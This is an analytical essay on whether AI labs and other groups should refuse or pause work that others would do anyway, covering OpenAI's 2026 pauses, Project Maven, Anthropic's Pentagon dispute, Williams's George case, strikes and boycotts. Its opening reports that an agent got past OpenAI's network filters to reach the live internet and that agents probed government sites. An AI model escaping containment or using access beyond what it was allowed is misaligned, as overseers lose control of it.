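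The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its safety case, the company had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The wider halt may have been shorter, since OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run.

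These pauses disprove the literal claim that no laboratory can stop alone. In August, OpenAI held back its newest models even though a close competitor saw no need to do the same. OpenAI told Condon (2026) that it expects to "hit pause" again (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

They are much weaker evidence about a long pause, partly because a competitor can't do much in two weeks. Suppose two equal laboratories double their capability every four months, and one stops completely while the other continues. In the contest model, the stopped laboratory's share falls from 50% to 48% after two weeks, 26% after six months and 11% after a year. Customers would also start to leave, and so would researchers who want to work on the best models. OpenAI kept its products running, so its case provides little evidence about these departures.

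The September pause also had a clear end, because OpenAI had found a hole in a filter that it could fix and test before starting again. A laboratory that stopped because it could not tell whether its model was secretly hostile might have no fix to test and no date for resuming. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits and angry customers whatever its rivals do. The founding argument requires a laboratory to hold back when it would gain by continuing and most of the danger falls on everyone else.

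The hold on OpenAI's largest run would be a better test if the company published how long it lasted and how far it set OpenAI back. By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were using the company's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for common standards. According to a summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they argue that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and say the pause in training and evaluation put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. A company that wants rules for its competitors has a reason to stress that disadvantage, but Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in February. Both companies were founded so that careful people would be at the front of AI development, and both now say that being there isn't enough to let them stop for long.

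### Joining a laboratory one thinks is dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) why he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future, and he thought no company had a plan for superintelligence that would reduce the risk to a level a prudent civilisation would accept.

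Carlsmith nevertheless expected to do more good inside the company than outside it. Whether a company should exist is a separate question from whether a given person should work there, because the company will exist even if that person turns the job down. An applicant has to compare what they would do in the job with what the next candidate would do, and with what they could achieve elsewhere. In a job shaping how a widely used model behaves, two candidates could differ considerably in their effect. Carlsmith also recognised that working at Anthropic might make it harder for him to think and speak freely about the company.

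This reasoning is sound for one person but weaker when a hundred people act on it. Each careful researcher who joins may be right that the company would manage without them, but together they give it skill and a good reputation, and leave fewer independent experts to criticise it. A person can allow for this by treating their decision as one that many similar people are also making. Joining is then harder to justify for work that mainly makes models more powerful, while the case for doing safety work that few others would do is less affected.

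### The case that these laboratories should not exist

The strongest objection to the bet is that it has repeatedly produced the race it was meant to make safer. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI because they didn't want to leave AI to Google. People who distrusted OpenAI's direction left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Each group added a competitor because it thought the existing ones couldn't be trusted, and the field went from one dominant laboratory to several. In the racing model described earlier, adding one more equally matched team could raise the risk of disaster from zero to a third.

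Events in 2022 support this. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from general release, partly out of concern for its reputation. Anthropic also held back the first Claude, but this delayed the public release of capable chatbots by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Google hurried out a competitor within months. Satya Nadella, who headed OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, said he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google, the company Altman had feared in 2015, had been more hesitant than OpenAI to release a chatbot. It did so under pressure from OpenAI, the laboratory founded to be careful.

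Safety research also contributed to the competition. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They saw this as a way to make AI do what people want, and it later helped to turn raw language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Several of Anthropic's founders had also worked on scaling laws at OpenAI. Their finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data gave every company a reason to spend more.

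Defenders of these laboratories can argue that much of this would have happened anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Meta and Chinese companies had the money to build large ones. Perhaps the careful laboratories brought powerful AI forward by only a year or two. But they argue for caution on the grounds that safety research needs more time, so they can't treat a year or two as trivial.

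Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods, however good their intentions. If they are right, the careful laboratory's risk is about the same as its rivals', q(r₁ − r₂) is close to zero, and any extra speed makes its presence harmful. Someone who thinks precautions make a large difference can reject this but must explain why competition won't erode those precautions.

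The objection is a stronger argument against founding such a laboratory than for closing one now. In 2015, OpenAI's founders could have pressed for regulation instead of starting a laboratory, which would have left Google with fewer serious competitors. If Anthropic closed in 2026, its rivals would still have their models and would probably gain many of its staff and customers. Closing it could still reduce the danger, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggested, but it would also remove a company that publicly discloses its risks and has sometimes persuaded others to do the same. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly another company would take its place and how careful that company would be.

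## Whether someone else will do what one refuses

Anthropic's founders believed that if they did not build powerful AI, less careful people would. A scientist could use the same argument to defend working on nerve gas, and philosophers were debating such a case half a century ago.

### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented the story of George in 1973 to criticise utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best consequences. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells it, George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry, but poor health limits the jobs he can take. His wife has to work, which strains the family, especially the small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons.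 The older man replies that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory disappear. In Williams's original, he adds that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the research faster.

If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer even if the older chemist is right about the next candidate.

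Glover (1975) observes that few people take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, yet anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to answer. He separates it from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. To illustrate the second excuse, he imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat. If each bandit steals one person's lunch, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover argues that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. For the same reason, a company that supplies one small part of a surveillance system can't excuse itself by the size of the part. George's case is harder because his work would make a noticeable difference,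 but somebody else would probably make the same difference if he refused.

### The arithmetic of being replaced

Let H be the harm if a group takes part, p the chance that somebody replaces it if it refuses, and H′ the harm the replacement does. The harm prevented by refusing is then H − pH′.

Suppose George would do 10 units of harm in the job and the keener chemist would do 12. If the chance of replacement is 90%, refusing leads to an expected harm of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 units, which is 0.8 more than if George took the job. If the chance is 50%, the expected harm is 6 units, so refusing prevents 4. The two choices break even when the chance of replacement equals George's harm divided by the other chemist's, which here is 10/12, or about 83%.

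On this formula, refusing can't make things worse if the replacement would do no more harm than George, even if someone is certain to take the job. The older chemist therefore needs to show both that the next candidate is likely to take the job and that he would do more harm than George. People who say that someone else will do it often argue only that a replacement is likely.

The formula also leaves out delay, cost to the buyer, and the message a refusal sends. The table adds each to the case where replacement is likely.

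| What happens after a refusal | Chance of replacement | Harm the replacement does | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement starts at once | 90% | 12 | −0.8 |
| It starts three months late on a two-year project | 90% | 10.5 | 0.55 |
| It charges 20% more and the buyer's budget is fixed | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| The refusal persuades some other candidates to refuse | 80% | 12 | 0.4 |

Any one of these modest changes is enough to make refusing worthwhile, but none is guaranteed. The buyer may extend the project by three months or find a bigger budget, and then the delay or the higher price prevents nothing.

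The message a refusal sends matters most when there are few possible replacements. With three other suppliers, each with an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 87.5%. If the refusal cuts each supplier's chance of agreeing to 40%, the overall chance falls to 78%, which is below the break-even point. With ten other suppliers, it would still be over 99%, even at 40% each. Glover calls such knock-on effects "spirals". Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that when they occur, an act that seems to make no difference does make some.

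The older chemist's argument has another gap. If George takes the job, the keener chemist may well find work in another weapons laboratory, in which case George would have slowed one project without slowing the field.

### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to identify objects such as vehicles and buildings in drone footage using AI, and Google supplied some of the software. About 4,000 Google employees signed a protest letter and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

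Google could easily afford to refuse the contract, which it valued at $9 million. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in almost $137 billion that year. The principles had a larger potential cost. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them.

Other companies kept working on Maven. By the end of 2019, according to Business Insider, the data-analysis company Palantir had taken over Google's work. In 2024 a military official told Bloomberg that Maven's tools had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

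A company that refuses work on principle can also show its competitors that the work is available. Google's refusal does not seem to have made its competitors less willing to work with the American armed forces. Within months, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both said publicly that their companies would continue to do so.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. That July, Google won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In December, its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new chatbot platform.

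In the formula, p was close to 1 for Maven. H′ may have been larger than H, since Palantir had no objection to helping armies find targets, but Google's role might also have grown in that direction if it had stayed. Google's departure may have slowed Maven, since the company had some of the best image-recognition researchers in the world, but nobody has measured the delay. The refusal kept Google out of weapons work for several years, as the protesters had asked, but there is little sign that it kept anyone else out.

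### Anthropic refuses two uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on those two uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

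Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic did not oppose all military work, since its military terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. Here the buyer was making the older chemist's argument. Hegseth then threatened that if Anthropic did not give in by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat undercuts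 the remark about other vendors, because a buyer who can easily replace a supplier has no need to compel it.

On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Congress wrote the law behind that label to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

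OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Sam Altman said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that OpenAI would add technical safeguards. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

The terms were open to doubt because Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, and the wording OpenAI published permitted all lawful purposes. A prohibition in a contract with such a clause may forbid little that the law allows. After heavy criticism and a consumer boycott, OpenAI amended the agreement within days to say that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans.

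### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company a security risk. On 4 March, after the label had been signed, the Pentagon's lead negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

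The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other label, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to fear that heavily restricted AI might shut down mid-operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the San Francisco case, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach or switch off a model once the military had installed it. A model might still refuse a task because of its training, without any action by Anthropic, though the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each model before using it.

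On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

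Even a complete victory in court would not bring back Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. Lin noted in the order that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The lawsuits are about whether the government may also drive away Anthropic's other customers.

### What Anthropic's refusal changed

The Pentagon replaced Claude, but not quickly. In September, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven, which had run on Claude, had switched months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported in October that the Pentagon had planned to remove Claude by the end of August but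 finished later because so many systems contained it. In the meantime, the Pentagon had expanded its work with OpenAI, xAI and Google. Google had refused to work on Maven in 2018 but was now one of the companies replacing Claude.

Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that by mid-October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was saying the change had had no operational impact. Michael had been Anthropic's opponent in the negotiations and Palantir runs Maven, so neither man was likely to admit to problems, but nobody has produced evidence of a serious loss. The move took a little over seven months. For the military's AI work in general, p was close to 1.

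The chance of replacement for the two refused uses is harder to judge. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, there was little harm to prevent, and the dispute was about who sets the limits. If it was false, how much harm the refusal prevented depends mostly on the new suppliers' terms. Suppose full compliance by Anthropic would have done 10 units of harm and replacement was certain. If OpenAI's amended terms hold the harm to 6 units, the refusal prevented 4. If those terms are only for show, or if the Pentagon can simply use Grok for whatever OpenAI forbids, the refusal prevented almost no harm.

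The refusal may have improved those terms. OpenAI would have had less reason to promise limits, or to tighten them a few days later, if Anthropic had quietly signed. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The basic formula omits the message that a refusal sends, and the evidence for that message is better here than in the Maven case.

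The government was also warning other suppliers. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that saw this might well keep its objections to itself, which would make the next company that refuses easier to replace.

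Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. The Pentagon now buys from several companies, so the next company to refuse will probably cause less delay than Anthropic did. A supplier that is hard to replace has bargaining power, but using that power encourages the buyer to find alternatives.

Anthropic did keep some of that power. In April it announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and gave government agencies access for defensive work. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. The government had called the company a danger to national security, but it still wanted a product it could not easily get elsewhere.

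Anthropic's refusal is in tension with its founding argument, which suggests that a careful supplier should keep working with the Pentagon and do what good it can. Anthropic refused to drop its limits even though a rival was ready to step in. It told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That argument is about Anthropic's identity, so it would hold even if the refusal changed nothing.

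### Integrity

Williams made an argument of this kind for George. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent others from doing as for what they do themselves, which Williams called negative responsibility. If George accepts this, his decision depends on the plans of the keener chemist. He has to put aside his opposition to chemical weapons and do the work himself whenever someone worse would otherwise do it.

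But people build their lives around what Williams called projects and commitments. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) gives the example of a father who is committed to caring for his own son rather than for whichever child is neediest. Somebody who would drop such a commitment as soon as doing so would produce better results overall hardly has the commitment. Williams thought that asking George to do this was an attack on his integrity, meaning the connection between his beliefs and his actions.

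Williams did not claim that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other famous case, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 people. Their captain offers to let 19 go if Jim kills one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, but that utilitarians were wrong to find the choice obvious.

It is less clear that an organisation can have integrity in this sense. A company has no inner life to damage, and its managers can change its mission by a vote. But a value-driven group has made promises to the people who joined it, worked for it or gave it money. A peace charity that took over drone analysis because a worse contractor was next in line would break those promises, even if its calculation was correct. The fifth premise of the argument for adoption, that joining in leaves the group's purpose intact, can therefore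 be false even if the other four are true.

Fairness is a further reason to refuse work that someone else will do anyway. Glover contrasted someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with someone who doesn't vote, which adds to nobody's burden. One objection in the Pomona notes on his paper is that shirking can be unfair even when nobody else has to do more. If several suppliers have agreed to turn down a contract, one that accepts it treats the others unfairly, even if an outsider would otherwise have won it.

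### Degrees of complicity

Most groups have options between building weapons and having nothing to do with them. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that complicity in a wrong comes in degrees. The degree depends on how bad the wrong is, whether the contributor acted freely and knew what it was contributing to, and how much the contribution mattered. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes the complicity worse.

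Being replaceable reduces a contributor's blame but doesn't remove it, because it affects only one of these factors, how central the contribution is to the wrong. A contribution that someone else would have made is less central than one that nobody else could make. Lepora and Goodin still count it if it could have turned out to be essential, as it would have if the replacement had backed out.

On this account, a company that sells the Pentagon a word processor is barely complicit in an unlawful air strike, while one that knowingly trains a model to choose the targets is heavily complicit. In early 2026, Anthropic was somewhere between the two. It helped with intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, and it relied on a contract to prevent two uses that it had no technical way to detect or stop. Someone who thinks American military operations are often wrong would say Anthropic refused too little.

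Complicity can also be justified. In 1994 more than a million Rwandans fled to camps in what was then Zaire. The people who had organised the genocide controlled many of the camps, taxed the refugees' aid and used it to rebuild their forces. Aid agencies had to choose between helping murderers and abandoning people who needed food and medicine. The French section of MSF pulled out that November, while other agencies, including other sections of MSF, stayed. Lepora and Goodin don't think either choice was free of wrong. A group can decide that it should contribute to a wrong for a greater good and still owe something to the people it has wronged.

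### Whether clean hands are selfish

George's wife might reasonably complain that he is putting his conscience before his children's welfare. Glover discussed Williams's argument under the name "the Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who declared that lies might rule the world, but not through him. Glover worried that a person who follows this principle however much it harms others is being possessive about his own virtue. He saw some practical value in it, since people who refuse to go along with the powerful make it easier for others to refuse, but this again justifies refusal by its effects.

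Williams replied in a later essay that a person is morally self-indulgent when he mainly cares about being the sort of person who does the right thing. George may have no such concern. He may simply be horrified by what the gas does to people, in which case his attention is on the victims rather than himself. For Williams, integrity describes someone who acts on whatever he most deeply cares about, and is not itself a motive.

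This shows that George isn't acting from vanity, but it doesn't show that he should refuse. Someone with good motives can still impose too great a loss on other people. A group can test its motives by asking whether it would refuse if nobody ever found out. To judge the loss, it has to look at who bears it. If Anthropic loses revenue, much of the loss falls on its owners and staff, who chose to join a company with a stated mission, whereas if an aid agency leaves a camp, patients who were never consulted may die.

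Replaceability weakens the charge of selfishness. If an equally skilled agency takes over the clinic, the patients lose nothing, and the departing staff no longer have to work alongside killers. The same holds for harmful work. If George's replacement would be equally productive, the weapons arrive on the same day whatever he does, and apart from the cost to his family he is free to follow his conscience. The charge is strongest when the replacement would be much worse than the refuser. A group should find out who the replacement is likely to be before assuming this, since most people easily believe they are better than whoever comes next.

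## Refusing together: boycotts, strikes and joint pledges

The laboratory can replace George only because the keener chemist is willing to take the job. If every qualified chemist turned it down, the laboratory would have nobody to hire, and George's refusal would be part of the reason. Whether one refusal leads to others depends on how many refusals each onlooker needs to see before joining in.

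### One person in a hundred

Granovetter (1978) called this number a person's threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds are almost identical.

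The same arithmetic applies to 100 charities deciding whether to refuse AI. If their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, only one charity refuses. But if either charity with a threshold of 2 refuses anyway, there are two refusers, which is enough for the other to join, and the remaining 97 then follow in turn. If the thresholds are instead 0, 3, 3, 3, 4 and so on, and a charity with a threshold of 3 refuses early, there are still only two refusers and no others join.

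In both cases, the charity sees one other group refusing and 98 using AI, so it can't tell whether its own refusal would lead the others to refuse. Refusing may still be worth trying, because a 1% chance of bringing in 98 others adds about one refuser on average.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each person occasionally act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3% at one of their settings. Outcomes then depended much less on any single threshold, because somebody would often fill a gap by happening to act early. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one charity, and depends more on how willing the whole group is.

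### The writers' strike

Hollywood's screenwriters voted on whether to strike, so no writer had to walk out first and hope that colleagues would follow. The Writers Guild of America had asked the studios for limits on AI in its 2023 contract. According to the union, the studios refused and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. Almost 98% of the members who voted authorised a strike, and about 11,500 writers stopped work on 2 May.

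The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike lasted 148 days. Under the contract that ended it, a studio can't count AI as a writer or use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The studio must tell writers when material it gives them comes from AI, and it can't require them to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

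The strike worked mainly because the union controlled the supply of labour. The major studios hired writers under the union's contract. Union rules barred members from working for a struck company, and the union could refuse future membership to outsiders who did. In the terms used for George, the chance of replacement was low. Language models in 2023 also could not write a script that a studio would want to film. Models have since improved so much that studios might hold out longer against the same strike today.

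The writers were also striking over pay and staffing, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, walked out in July, which put more pressure on the studios. Limits on AI may have been among the easier demands for the studios to concede, because the technology was not yet much use to them. Still, the writers won rules that bound their employers, which no individual writer could have done by refusing to use ChatGPT.

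### The ChatGPT boycott

Customers are harder to organise than union members. QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, began in early 2026 after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated millions to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. Some supporters also objected that the immigration agency ICE screened résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. At first, about 17,000 people pledged on the campaign's website to cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. In February, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and the campaign then grew enormously.

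The organisers' own figures are hard to reconcile. In March they claimed on their website that 2.5 million people had taken some action, including 1.5 million who had cancelled paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, they said 4.5 million people had joined but estimated that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either number.

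If 200,000 is right, OpenAI lost 0.4% of the 50 million subscribers it had reported in February to the boycott. At $20 a month each, that is $48 million a year. OpenAI normally loses far more customers than this. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of American card payments, which found that the four main AI companies kept between 20% and 45% of their paying customers for a year. Even if OpenAI kept 45% of its subscribers worldwide, about 75,000 would leave on an average day, so the boycott's cancellations would equal less than three days of normal losses.

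Phone data show a sharp reaction that faded. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the United States than in the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* soon called the backlash "short-lived".

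These data don't show a lasting loss to OpenAI's business that can be attributed to the boycott. ChatGPT uninstalls were about five times as high in March as a year earlier, and a little over twice as high in April (Shopifreaks, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April*, 2026). ChatGPT had roughly doubled its users over that year, so growth alone could explain most of the April figure. OpenAI had also missed targets for users and revenue, according to the same article, but the user target was for the end of 2025, before the boycott began. In the card study, whose data end in April, OpenAI still had the largest share of payments (Nordqvist, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, 2026). The card records can't show why people cancelled, and switching rose whenever a company released a major new model.

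OpenAI did change its behaviour slightly. It amended the Pentagon agreement within days, and Altman called his handling of the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". Journalists and OpenAI's own employees were also criticising the deal, so the boycott deserves only part of the credit. The boycotters' demands went much further than these changes. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political committees, and they wanted the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign was still asking people to delete ChatGPT in June, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

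The organisers follow the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's advice that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. A ChatGPT user could switch to Claude in minutes and give up very little, so even people with no interest in protest could join. The ease of switching also limits what the boycott can achieve, because customers move between AI companies without using AI less. The boycott still rewards a company for refusing a contract, which may make the next company a little more willing to refuse.

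A boycott can also target larger customers. The organisers say that a supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract with OpenAI worth more than $1 million a year. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose as much revenue as from losing more than 4,000 individual subscribers.

### Whether to shame the users

Some people who refuse AI also condemn those who use it. Decolonial Futures warns that shame drives AI use underground and divides possible allies. People who already agree become more certain, while the undecided fall silent or drift away. Critics also overlook how AI is helping people who face other disadvantages. The essay argues that moral pressure alone has never stopped a useful technology, such as cars or smartphones, once it was widespread. It says that people who abstain on grounds of conscience deserve respect and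 should show the same respect to those who don't abstain.

In the threshold model, shame has two opposite effects. It makes using AI less comfortable, so some people will refuse sooner. But it also leads some people to hide their use, and they look like refusers. A charity that refused because it thought 40 others had done so might find that only 15 really had. Once a few secret users were caught, the real refusers would have reason to doubt the whole count.

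Campaigners mostly reply that they are not attacking users. QuitGPT's organisers say "we are not an anti-AI movement". Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a volunteer with Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of AGI until effective regulation is in place. She fears that AI will wipe out humanity but also sees its potential. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, demands strict regulation of AI companies in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

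This is a good answer for campaigns that keep to it, but it is hard to criticise a product without implying something about its customers. One article supporting the boycott was called *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT to write job applications could reasonably feel accused.

### A call for everyone to stop

In autumn 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group that defends press freedom, signed the call along with other members of the free-expression network IFEX, according to its *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

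Because the demand covers every country and company, it avoids the usual objection that whoever stops will fall behind. But the signatories had little to bargain with. Unlike the studios, which needed the writers' scripts, AI laboratories need nothing from a press-freedom group, so such a group can only try to persuade governments. No major government or laboratory took up the moratorium that autumn. Neither Britain's Manchester Compact nor the common standards that OpenAI's leaders wanted would stop development.

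Other groups asked for less. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued during the UN General Assembly in September, three organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. According to Fortune (2026), a letter in July called for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at once. Narrower demands are easier to support but may leave more of the danger in place.

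A coalition has more power if some of its members can withhold something. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) range from the Congress of Christian Leaders to Pause AI, and include SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. Actors and teachers can strike, though endorsing the declaration doesn't commit them to striking.

### Pledges that wait for others

Joint refusals hold more easily when there are few suppliers. If each member of an agreement has a 90% chance of keeping to it, independently of the others, the chance that every member does is 73% with three members but only 12% with 20. The Writers Guild had thousands of members, but its rules made them behave almost like a single supplier.

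Members also need to see whether the others are complying. Picketers and missing scripts are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether a charity's fundraiser is using a chatbot at home. A large training run is somewhere in between, because it needs a lot of computing power but happens inside a company's own systems.

Many groups would refuse AI if others did, but none wants to go first. An assurance pledge is designed for this problem, since it binds nobody until enough groups have signed. Among the 100 charities with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on, only one refuses, because no charity has a threshold of 1. If someone offers them a pledge to refuse AI that takes effect at 50 signatures, the 50 charities with thresholds of 49 or less can sign without risk. Once they all sign, the pledge takes effect, and the other 50 charities then join one after another.

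The organiser of a joint pledge has to choose carefully how many charities must sign before it takes effect. If all of them must, one stubborn charity can block the pledge. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has the same weakness. The landmine treaty took effect once 40 states had ratified it, so Russia's absence could not stop it.

Reaching a pledge's signature target doesn't guarantee that signers will keep their word. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached 20,000 in February 2016, but only about 6,000 people had moved by 2022. A conditional pledge also needs someone to enforce it in a prisoner's dilemma, though not in a stag hunt.

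### Why companies can't simply agree

Because only a few laboratories build the most powerful AI, they may be well placed to slow down together, but agreeing to do so can expose them to lawsuits. Amodei published his call for a joint slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to compete less, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

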